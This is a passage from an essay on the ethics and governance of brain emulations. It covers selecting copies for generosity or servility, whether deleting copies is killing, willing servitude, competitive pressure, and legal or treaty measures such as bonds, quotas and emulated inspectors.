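Selecting a mind can also be gentler than reshaping one. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, an emulation that a company builds by blending the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Emma starts out incoherent, so the company adjusts, tests and partly erases her for millions of subjective years until she is useful and safe. Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs the company may be committing: creating her, destroying her many earlier versions, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her any political voice.

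An owner who selects among copies of one scanned person has no need to brainwash or stunt them, because each copy starts with a working mind and values of its own, and selection alters neither. But a careful owner would hide tests of generosity in an ordinary working day, which involves deception and surveillance. An owner who can't change an ungenerous copy also has more reason to delete it.

The harm from choosing may fall mainly on other workers. If the legal wage were high enough, as in the earlier wage example, owners would employ only givers. No keeper has a right to the job. But an owner who copies one unusually eager assistant a million times might put every other assistant out of work, unlike a shop that hires just one.

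There is a similar debate about whether parents should choose embryos for moral traits. Supporters point out that everyone benefits from kinder neighbours, and critics ask who gets to decide which traits are moral. The comparison is useful because parents who pick one embryo over another determine who comes to exist without changing anybody's character. But a genetic score would predict generosity only weakly at best, so the child could still grow up selfish, while an emulation starts work with the trait its owner wanted. An embryo also has no memories or plans, so most people would see discarding one as very different from deleting a trained adult mind.

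### Is deleting a copy like killing someone?

Suppose a copy of a clerk works for an afternoon, and its employer then deletes it while the original clerk carries on. Some people would say the clerk has only lost an afternoon's memories. Patients under sedation sometimes talk to the doctor during an operation and remember nothing the next day, and nobody thinks a patient died. Other people would say there were two clerks that afternoon and one is now dead.

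How long ago a copy was made matters a great deal if deleting it is a kind of forgetting, but much less if each copy is a separate person. The table compares the two views for the owner who trains 1,000 copies and deletes all but one.

| Training before deletion | Total experience lost, if deletion is forgetting | Deaths, if each copy is a person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One hour | 42 days | 999 |
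| One day | 2.7 years | 999 |
| One year | 999 years | 999 |
| Ten years | 9,990 years | 999 |

The totals may overstate the loss from short trials, since no copy in the first row loses more than an hour. In the last row, each copy loses ten years, during which it may have married or learned a trade. Erasing ten years of a patient's memory would be a terrible injury, even if nobody called it death. So someone who sees deletion as forgetting can accept daily resets for shop assistants and still object to resetting the port manager after a decade. They should also care how the copies felt before deletion, because forgetting pain later doesn't make it hurt less at the time.

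The comparison with sedation is imperfect because the patient who talked to the doctor is the one who wakes up the next day, whereas the original clerk never lived through the copy's afternoon, and the copy never wakes up. How much this matters depends on what makes someone the same person over time, which philosophers haven't settled.

If each copy is a separate person, even a copy that has run for one minute has a lot to lose, because it already has an adult's plans and the wish to carry them out. On one common account, death is bad because of the future it takes away. Bradley and Saad note that an emulation might then lose far more than a human, since it could live indefinitely. A copy with hardware for only one more day would lose much less, but an owner who controls the hardware can hardly use that shortage as an excuse.

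The time since copying might still matter on this view. When a day-old copy dies, the original can finish the novel they both wanted to write, but nobody can replace the friendships a copy has made over ten years of living separately.

Owners might claim that they had to delete the failures. Bradley and Saad reject self-defence as an excuse in Emma's case, partly because many of the versions the company destroyed were too confused to threaten anyone, and because the company had created whatever danger she posed. They think a better defence would be that the company's other treatment of her had made her life worse than death. An owner who followed Shulman's training scheme, with its many impaired copies, might often be able to say this truthfully, but it would be a poor excuse because the owner had caused the damage.

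Selection doesn't require deletion, because an owner could stop the unsuccessful copies, store their files, and restart them when hardware became cheaper. Bradley and Saad object that backups would multiply wrongful creation, and ask what would stop someone from eventually destroying them. The first objection seems weak for stored candidates, because a file that nobody runs adds no new person. The second is more serious, since a bankrupt firm stops paying for storage. Storage is still much better than deletion if deletion is death, and it wastes little if deletion is harmless.

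### Can it be right to create someone who is glad to serve?

In *Designing People to Serve*, a 2011 book chapter, Petersen imagines a machine called the Person-o-Matic that makes a person to almost any specification, and asks which of its buttons we may press. Using it to make an ordinary baby seems no worse than using existing fertility treatments. Making someone who loves mathematics or dislikes tobacco achieves what good parents already try to achieve through upbringing. Other buttons make a person who likes nothing better than helping others, or one who loves doing laundry. Petersen finds it surprisingly hard to say where pressing a button becomes wrong.

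One objection is that a person designed to love laundry isn't free. Petersen answers with a thought experiment. Over millions of years, natural selection might produce humans with a much stronger passion for art, and it would be odd to call them less free than we are. If a machine made an exact duplicate of one of these people, the duplicate should be as free as the original. Petersen thinks the same reasoning applies to a passion for laundry. He also points out that Labrador retrievers really want to fetch, even though breeders gave them that desire.

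Immanuel Kant thought it wrong to use a person merely as a means to someone else's ends. Petersen replies that a person who loves laundry is pursuing her own ends while she cleans our clothes. He wouldn't force her to continue if she changed her mind. If the laundry ran out, he thinks we would have a duty to dirty some clothes for her.

Many people will still feel that something is wrong. Lucius Caviola, in a post quoted by Effective Altruism Forum user rgb, asks readers to imagine engineers giving a group of humans the desire to be servants. He writes that this would feel wrong even if the servants were happy. Petersen admits that he sometimes shares this feeling, but he distrusts it because people have often reacted similarly to others with a different skin colour or religion.

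### Could the servant complain about being created?

Suppose that a life of laundry is less fulfilling than a life of sculpture. Petersen asks who is worse off if we press the button that makes a launderer instead of a sculptor. The launderer is no worse off, because she would never have existed if we had made the sculptor. This is an example of the non-identity problem, in which an act seems wrong even though the person it appears to harm owes her existence to it and has a life worth living. One answer is that an act can be wrong without making any particular person worse off, if a different choice would have led to more well-being overall.

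Petersen accepts that this might make it wrong to create the launderer instead of the sculptor. He doesn't think it would be wrong to create both, since the launderer then adds a worthwhile life without replacing a better one. But this defence requires enough hardware to run everyone. If an owner has a fixed number of machines, each copy that loves data entry uses hardware that could have run a mind with a better life.

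The non-identity problem also protects owners of emulations less than it might seem to. If an owner copies Ben rather than Ann because Ben will put up with more, Ben's copies can't say they would have been better off if the owner had chosen Ann. But they can still complain about their terms, because the owner could have started them from the same file with shorter hours. A strict philosopher might reply that copies with different contracts would be different people, but we wouldn't say that a baby would have been a different person if born in a better hospital.

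Bradley and Saad consider a similar defence, in which the company argues that Emma's life is good on balance and that the realistic alternative was not to create her. They answer with Schwitzgebel's example that you can't justify punching a colleague by pointing out that you once helped her get a pay rise. They also think that happiness in one copy's life can't make up for wrongs done to another, and that the company was wrong to create Emma for its own purposes when it could foresee how much harm it would do her. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue that creating a being probably gives us extra duties towards it, like those parents have towards a child.

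### Would a willing servant lack self-respect?

In their 2020 chapter, Schwitzgebel and Garza reply to Petersen with the example of a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that recommends its own rump to diners and looks forward to becoming steak. The cow has a mind like ours and will be horribly disappointed if a diner orders salad. Schwitzgebel and Garza think its makers were wrong to give it such a mind and then make it value its life less than a stranger's dinner. Their own example is Robo-Jeeves, a butler who shares all his owner's opinions and would gladly die to prevent a 1% chance of his owner's death. They propose that any artificial being with human moral status should have a proper sense of its own worth.

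Petersen defends designing people to serve, but says it would be wrong to design people who crave dangerous tasks. Schwitzgebel and Garza answer that servitude has often led to early death. If a servant like Robo-Jeeves takes nothing for himself, his owner will have the medicine and the life vest when they both need them.

Emulations that gave their earnings away could have the same problem. In the wage example, a keeper that saves its surplus for a year has $40,000. If it loses its job, this will pay for about 76 years of running at a thousandth of normal speed. A giver that loses its job has no savings and depends on the goodwill of whoever received its money.

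People can give and still respect themselves. The surgeon who returns part of her salary to her hospital may think she matters as much as her patients do. A clerk who hands over his surplus because he thinks the shareholders matter more than him is closer to Robo-Jeeves. An owner testing for generosity might not be able to tell them apart, since both return $20 an hour, and the clerk may be the more reliable giver.

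How someone came to want to serve may matter too. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine Sun Probe, a conscious spacecraft designed to dive joyfully into the Sun for science. Another spacecraft, Second Probe, comes to the same wish after growing up in a robot family and considering other ways to live. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe chooses more freely, and that makers should give such beings enough time and experience to reconsider their values. Bales (2024) also argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing willing servants with moral status would violate their autonomy.

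An emulation chosen for its generosity would start out more like Second Probe. The person scanned had a childhood, met people with other values, and became generous without an investor making them so. Selection therefore avoids an objection that applies to editing. But an owner who resets the emulation every morning loses much of this advantage, because the emulation never has more than a day to reconsider.

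Petersen's defence also fits selection better than it fits Emma. Bradley and Saad point out that his machine makes willing servants from scratch, whereas the company has to train Emma for a very long time before she is willing, and much of that training may have wronged her by then. An owner who found a suitable person could skip the training.

### Does a willing worker get a fair deal?

Bradley and Saad think the company would be exploiting Emma even if she were delighted to file tax returns without pay, because it controls her completely and helped to shape her attitudes. They doubt that paying her would solve the problem if she couldn't look for other work or easily use the money.

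Bostrom's givers would be better off than Emma if they had a legal right to their wages and could spend them as they liked. The owner would still be arranging to employ only people who won't keep their $20 an hour, though he wouldn't be stealing it. He would be rather like a landlord who rents only to tenants who never ask for repairs. The tenants may be content, but the landlord keeps money he should have spent on repairs.

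Selecting minds for generosity, even without tampering with them, may be an ugly way to treat people if the owner values their generosity only because it stops them from asking for more. Chomanski, a philosopher, thinks it may well be immoral to build artificial servants with humanlike moral status, but that criminal law shouldn't prevent it, except perhaps when the servants would be extremely servile.

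### Would the work be pleasant?

How bad this would be depends largely on how the workers feel. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks whether the most productive work would be enjoyable. He warns against judging this by how we would feel in an emulation's place, because owners could adjust its mood with the software equivalent of drugs or surgery. Owners who cared only about profit would choose whatever mood got the most work done.

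In Bostrom's hopeful case, that mood is joyful eagerness. Emulations need never be ill or hungry, and because virtual scenery is cheap, they might work in mountaintop palaces or beside a lagoon. Their economy could be close to paradise. His description of employers who start each copy rested after a holiday gives this picture some support, at least for short jobs.

Bostrom's grim case is that anxious workers who think only about avoiding mistakes might be more productive than happy ones. Most people today say they are fairly happy, but cheerfulness may have evolved because it impressed other people, not because it helped anyone work. Bostrom asks the reader to imagine running on a steep treadmill with no break until death, more than 49 years away. He doesn't predict this, but he thinks nobody knows enough to rule it out. He would therefore like someone to be able to intervene if things go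 badly, and emulations to have a way to end lives that are not worth living.

Very small differences in productivity could decide which case comes true. Suppose a contented clerk produces $100 an hour and a frightened copy of him produces $101. An owner with room for only one of them makes an extra dollar an hour by choosing the frightened clerk, however much worse that clerk's life is. If wages were near subsistence, a firm that chose the contented clerk might be unable to compete.

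Customers could pay a little more for work by contented emulated clerks, as some people do for free-range meat, but Bradley and Saad note that many people seem to prefer cheaper meat. They also point out that a company's incentive is to stop emulated workers from appearing to suffer, which isn't the same as stopping them from suffering. An owner who selected for cheerful behaviour might end up with minds that only act cheerful.

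Bradley and Saad don't think a firm's fear that a crueller rival will take over the market is enough on its own to justify mistreating its emulations. They observe that this fear is self-fulfilling, because firms that act on it create the competitive pressure they are afraid of. They accept, though, that the ethics of such competitive races is difficult.

### Is impartial generosity a better trait to select?

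A selector could look for people who would give their surplus to whoever needs it most, instead of to their owner. If a thousand emulations each give an owner $20 an hour, emulations as a group lose $20,000 an hour. If they give the money to struggling emulations instead, it stays within the group, and a giver who later struggles can hope for help.

Impartial generosity is also more compatible with self-respect than devotion to an owner is. Someone who cares equally about everybody has to count herself, so she can stop giving when she is the one in greatest need, while a person devoted to her owner might not stop even then. But an owner who selected for extreme generosity could still get people who, like the cow, sacrificed themselves for trivial gains to others.

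The selector's motives may be better too. An investor who copies people because they will enrich him has a financial interest in judging the practice acceptable. A charity that fills its offices with people who return their wages might do far more good with the money, but it has still decided that its workers should bear the cost, and someone who wants a more generous world could start by giving away his own income.

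If emulations had time to think about the two traits, they might also be more likely to keep their generosity than their devotion to service. Schwitzgebel and Garza point out that Robo-Jeeves's desires depend on his owner's, so he would have to rebuild them if his owner died. An emulation devoted to an investor might have a similar problem if he sold the firm. It is hard to think of a reason to make a rich investor slightly richer that would persuade anyone not already devoted to him. An impartial giver can point to the people her money helps, and give it to others if they need it more.

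Schwitzgebel and Garza argue that future thinkers may be wiser than we are, so we shouldn't limit them to the values we would choose for them. This is a reason not to try to fix even impartial generosity permanently. A selector who took it seriously would want to know whether people stay generous after they have had a real chance to change.

Suppose the selector runs 100 copies of a generous person for a subjective year, with free time, varied company and the best arguments against giving. If 80 of them still gave to strangers but only 20 still gave to their owner, the loyalty to the owner would look much less like a considered choice. The test would be less informative if the person was stubborn, since the copies might then keep any habit they started with. If each copy is a person, the selector would also have to keep all 100 running afterwards, because a test meant to respect their judgment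 shouldn't end in killing them.

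## Could laws or agreements steer the selection?

An owner who keeps every failed copy running, or refuses to select workers for meekness, has higher costs than a rival without such scruples. If hardware goes to the highest bidder, scrupulous owners will be outbid and become rare, just as workers who like long holidays will. A law that bound every owner would remove this disadvantage, but only if nobody could evade it or move to a country without it.

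### What might competition destroy?

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways in which emulations might lose what makes their lives worth living. In the first, they buy parts of their thinking from specialists. An emulation rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, a language module to write its letters, and eventually an executive module to run its life. Emulations that still do these things themselves are less efficient and gradually lose out. The economy might end up as a system of cooperating modules in which nobody is conscious. In the second, workers stay conscious, but friendship, music and play no longer give a competitive advantage, so the survivors do nothing but repetitive work.

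People also joke, dance and give money away to show off qualities that others can't see directly, so these habits might survive as advertising. Bostrom doubts it, because an auditor could inspect a mind and certify its qualities more cheaply. For example, customers might pay 3% more for an accountant whose donations suggest that she is honest, but not if an auditor can certify her honesty for 1%.

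Bostrom thinks we have no strong reason to believe or disbelieve that competition would lead to either scenario, and asks what could be done if it did.

### Could taxes protect traits that don't pay?

One approach is to stop unwanted minds from arising. Repeated checks could eliminate copying errors, but minds also change as they learn, and some people alive today would gladly give up all leisure to have more copies. Suppose one founder in a million is like this, and their emulations leave 10% more copies in each round than everyone else's. Those emulations would make up half the population after 145 rounds, which is less than three years if a round takes a week. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

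He therefore prefers to change which traits are profitable. A government could tax the kinds of mind that threaten to crowd out the ones we value, and give the money to the ones we value. In the earlier example of translators, an hour's work costs $5 from an emulation that never rests and $6.25 from one that spends a fifth of its time at leisure. Taxing the first kind to subsidize the second can close this gap.

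| Work done by emulations with leisure | Hourly tax on tireless workers | Hourly subsidy for the others | Cost of an hour's work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $0.125 | $1.125 | $5.125 |
| 50% | $0.625 | $0.625 | $5.625 |
| 90% | $1.125 | $0.125 | $6.125 |

Protecting a small leisured population therefore costs only 2.5% as much as the work. Firms would try to claim the subsidy by recording training as leisure. To prevent this, the tax office could count only the hours that an emulation can spend as it chooses, though one that loves its job might spend those hours working too.

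A tax could also make it less profitable to select workers who give their earnings back. In the earlier table, the best giver earned an owner $65.10 an hour if one candidate in 100 was a giver, compared with $58.50 from the best keeper. A 50% tax on gifts to employers would cost the owner $10 an hour and make the keeper the better choice. If one candidate in ten was a giver, the best giver would still earn the owner $62.40 after tax, so the rate would have to be higher. Owners could disguise the gifts, for example by renting hardware to their workers at twice the market price, so emulations would need the right to buy their running time elsewhere. Britain's Truck Act of 1831 dealt with a similar practice by making many employers pay wages in coin instead of goods from the company shop.

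People who care about leisured or generous minds could pay for them privately, but Bostrom gives three reasons not to rely on this. More productive minds might take the money by force or by influencing governments. The protected minds' values might drift. And each donor would be tempted to let the others pay. Suppose keeping such minds in existence is worth $10 to each of a million people, and would cost each of them $1. They would all gain if everyone paid, but one person's dollar makes almost no difference, so each has a reason to keep it. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* recommends taxation for goods of this kind, and warns that a world of millions of independent governments would have no way to make them all contribute.

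### Does this require a single world power?

Bostrom thinks only a singleton, or single world power, could steer the selection reliably. A country that subsidised leisure would produce less than one that didn't. Selection would then act on countries instead of individual emulations, and the country might drop its subsidy early for fear of falling behind.

His conclusion depends on several premises. Competition must favour minds we would regret, and protecting better ones must be expensive enough to matter. Countries that produce more must be able to use their lead to control the others, and separate countries must be unable to enforce agreements with one another. The singleton must also last and want to protect the right traits.

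Bostrom's premise that only a singleton could stop competitive pressure is open to doubt. Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* argues that a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or weapons that favour defence could each, in principle, stop it. Coordination isn't much of an exception to Bostrom's claim, because he counts a stable alliance, or even a widely enforced moral code, as a singleton. Defence is a clearer exception, because it could protect a country without any such arrangement. Assadi points out that North Korea's weapons give it much more influence than its small economy would. A leisured country with similar protection could survive beside a far richer neighbour. Bostrom would still call this a disaster if the neighbour took all the unclaimed resources in space, but a country that only wanted to preserve its way of life might be content.

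### How would limits on copying affect selection?

Recent American laws and bills on legal personhood are about artificial intelligence, but their wording might also cover emulations. In 2024 Utah barred government bodies from recognising artificial intelligence as a legal person, and a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 defined artificial intelligence to include software that simulates human thinking. If courts applied such rules to emulations, emulations would have no wages or votes of their own for other laws to protect.

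Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, imagine that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. They expect that societies would restrict births, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise bankrupt the welfare system. Parents might need a permit or have to pay a bond in advance to cover the child's needs. They think that if such rules would be acceptable for humans, similar ones may be acceptable for digital minds.

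A quota would reduce the advantage of emulations that accept every offer to be copied. If no clan may grow by more than 2% a year, a clan that accepts every offer grows no faster than one that fills its quota with the best offers. But a quota could also strengthen selection for emulations that return their surplus wages to their owners. In the translator example, the hourly wage falls to the $5 upkeep once there are 8,000 copies. If the law allows only 4,000, the wage stays at $10, and an owner makes an extra $5 an hour from a translator that returns its surplus. Owners who held the permits would use them to copy such translators. Emulations that held their own permits could keep the surplus and still find work.

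Owners could also run secret copies. In the LessWrong discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world*, one participant proposed that an illegal copy should take over its creator's property and legal rights. Another replied that an emulation about to copy itself has no reason to care whether it or the copy ends up with the property, and asked what would happen if it made 100 copies. Each might inherit too little to live on. The proposer admitted that the rule wouldn't deal with minds designed to be servile, which might never claim their inheritance.

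Inspecting computers would be a more direct answer. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) list ideas that they don't yet firmly endorse. One is that society will need some control over any computer able to run a digital mind, including private computers. To protect legitimate secrets, the inspector could be a digital mind that searches the machine, reports any crime, and discards its memories of everything else.

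### What would a duty to endow each copy do?

A bond that pays for a copy's upkeep restricts copying less if the copy is allowed to run slowly. At $5 an hour, an emulation costs $43,800 a year to run at normal speed. If investments return 5% a year, a bond of $876,000 would support it indefinitely. At a thousandth of normal speed, the bond would need to be only $876.

A large bond would favour clans that save or have rich patrons. Emulations that gave their surplus to strangers would struggle to afford copies, so a rule meant to protect new minds would also select against generosity. Exempting donors wouldn't work, because everyone would claim to be a donor. A small bond would harm generous clans less while still giving each copy some protection from deletion.

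An investor could evade the duty by choosing copies that would hand the endowment back on their first day, just as givers can undo a minimum wage. To prevent this, the law could require the money to be held in a trust that pays only for the copy's running time and that the copy can't give away. This might seem paternalistic, though pension schemes often stop people from spending their savings early, and the copy could still give away its wages.

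### Could each clan have one vote and one income?

If every copy were entitled to a basic income, a fund that could support a million emulations would be too small once an initial 1,000 had doubled ten times. Copying would make votes meaningless just as quickly. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that support any cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote.

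The participant in *Superintelligence 18* who suggested self-governing clans also wanted to give each clan, or "citizen unit", the same number of votes and the same basic income, whether it had one member or a billion. A clan could still make copies to earn wages, but extra copies would not increase its benefits. This would remove the selection for minds that multiply at public expense.

Copies grow apart, which makes this difficult. Another participant described a continuum between an exact copy and something more like a child, and asked at what point a member should gain the right to leave. The proposer suggested an annual quota of departures, tied to economic growth, with applicants running very slowly while they waited. A clan could abuse a right to leave by training its members to differ just enough to qualify as new citizens, for example in their hobbies but not their politics.

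The clan would gain nothing from this if its total votes and income stayed the same when it split. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a creator might have to share its voting power with its copies, and a participant in the LessWrong discussion proposed the same rule. This protects elections but could be very unfair to the copies. A member of a clan of one million would have a millionth of a vote, while someone who never made a copy would have a whole one. Another participant suggested making copies wait before they could vote, as children do. The wait would have to be in calendar time, since an emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week.

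Self-government would also let the head of a clan select its members. A clan that could delete its own members might keep only the obedient ones, and the proposer accepted that something like child protection services would have to intervene. Critics added that efficient clans might rob or outmanoeuvre the others. The scheme assumes a power strong enough to stop them, and one critic observed that almost any system is feasible under that assumption.

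### Could the law ban selection for servility?

Consent is too weak to protect workers if, as Bostrom and Shulman put it, "an unusually compliant individual can copy itself to form an enormous exploited underclass". They also want to avoid creating minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds would approve of their own creation. But they don't think it is generally wrong to design a mind with particular motives.

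Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discuss designing digital minds that would reliably support the rights of existing humans. They offer two reasons why this might be less troubling than engineering a child's wishes. A programmer has to give a new mind some preferences, so there may be no natural default to leave alone, and a digital mind might hold the chosen preference without inner conflict. Neither reason applies well to emulations. A scanned person already has preferences, and one added later might conflict with the rest of her personality.

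A ban on selecting servile templates would be hard to enforce because owners could say they had chosen the best worker. A regulator could sometimes use statistics to catch the ones who were lying. If one candidate in 100 is servile, a firm that picks ten templates for skill alone would almost never end up with ten servile ones. But a firm needs only one template. Among 10,000 honest firms with one template each, about 100 would have a servile workforce by accident, and a regulator couldn't tell them from firms that had broken the ban.

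The law could regulate how firms treat workers rather than why firms chose them. Limits on hours, a protected right to leave and heavy taxes on gifts to employers would make servility less profitable, whatever the owner intended. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that when someone alters a mind, an earlier saved state of that mind could observe the effects and veto the change.

Protection from exploitation wouldn't solve every problem with designed motives. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* considers propaganda bots created to influence an election. It argues, against the paper, that the main trouble afterwards is that the bots wanted something the rest of us don't want, not that they form an abused caste. A clan of fully free emulations could cause the same trouble if its founder had chosen members for their political loyalty.

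### Would strict countries fall behind?

Shulman worries that a country with strict rules would either abandon them or lose power to a country without them. His concern is strongest where rules slow growth. Suppose two economies start at the same size and the lax one doubles every four weeks. If strict rules reduce the other economy's number of doublings by 1%, the lax economy will be about 20% larger after two years. If they reduce it by 10%, the lax economy will be six times as large. A country might therefore be able to keep a rule that requires a small bond for each copy, but might have to abandon one that requires millions of failed trainees to be kept running.

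History offers examples on both sides. Assadi describes how early farmers displaced hunter-gatherers despite being more malnourished and diseased, because farmland fed more people and larger groups tended to win fights over land. Yet modern countries keep many rules that seem to hold them back, such as tight restrictions on nuclear power. Assadi warns against taking much comfort from this, because people today are unusually far above subsistence and technology changes so fast that competition has little time to eliminate customs that hold countries back. Emulations on subsistence wages would have much less room for error.

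Superorganisms would be especially hard for one country to control. Bostrom and Shulman note that such groups could spread across several countries, and that threats of personal punishment wouldn't deter their self-sacrificing members. Courts might have to punish the whole group or whoever created it. Bostrom and Shulman also advise the most ethically concerned countries and companies to seek joint action rather than adopt rules so burdensome that they can no longer compete.

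### Could copies police a treaty?

Joint action requires some way to catch cheats. Shulman proposes inspection teams of emulations. Suppose two rival countries agree not to train copies by methods that risk insanity. Each contributes a copy of an emulation it trusts, and the copies work together inside a program that protects them from tampering and whose code both countries can read. They all see the same sensor feeds from the site. Each can alert the outside world to a violation, but every message has to be short and public, so that nobody can hide secret information in it. After the inspection, the countries reset the team to a state saved beforehand, so the inspectors forget any military secrets they saw.

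Human inspectors can't forget on command, which is one reason countries keep them out of sensitive places. Copies of an emulated inspector could be made to forget what they saw, so a team of them could go almost anywhere. But the team could inspect only the computers it knew about, and Bostrom and Shulman think wider use of cryptography might make some things easier to hide. They point out that if two countries build an enforcement program together, the more skilled one might plant a flaw that the other can't find. They suggest that the less skilled country design the program, if it is able to, and the more skilled one check it.

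A dictator could use the same methods. Shulman imagines one trusted copy for each of the other residents, and says this could enforce a liberal constitution or create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Dictatorships often weaken when soldiers refuse orders or a new generation of officials loses faith in the regime, and resets would prevent both. Bostrom also accepts that a singleton might make oppression global and permanent. A government that used a force of these copies to stop owners from breeding servile workers would have to select the copies for loyalty.

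Bostrom and Shulman want several groups to share control of any automated police or army. Suppose five independent clans must all approve a major use of force. If each has a 10% chance of supporting a coup, the chance that all five will is one in 100,000. But if each has a 90% chance of supporting a needed reform, the chance that all five will is only 59%. Stronger protection against tyranny therefore makes it harder to correct a bad treaty. The protection is also much weaker if the clans have similar values or one of them can corrupt the rest.

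### Would countries agree in the first place?

In *No One Rules The World*, Hanson says that listeners at his talks about *The Age of Em* often ask how such a future could happen if most people wouldn't want it. He replies that they treat the future as a kind of average of everyone's wishes, but that coordination is very hard and large organisations are often weak, expensive and out of control. So far, he says, new technology has mostly appeared whenever someone somewhere wanted it enough, whatever the rest of the world thought.

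Assadi cites exceptions, such as the successful campaign to limit ozone-damaging chemicals and the similar restrictions on human cloning in very different countries. He also reports Hanson's suggestion that national elites may gradually merge into a global one that acts rather like a world government. But a country loses almost nothing by refusing to clone people, while it could lose most of its growth by refusing to copy its best workers. Countries would probably agree most easily on cheap rules for emulations, such as a small endowment for each copy, and least easily on rules that would stop a leading country from using its advantage.

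Shulman's inspectors would help more with keeping a treaty than with reaching one. Bostrom and Shulman likewise expect advanced software in general to be especially helpful for enforcing agreements, but less clearly helpful for bargaining. Countries would also have to start negotiating before they had well-tested emulations to send as inspectors. That might be the best time to negotiate, because a country that doesn't yet know whether it will lead has a reason to want limits on the leader.
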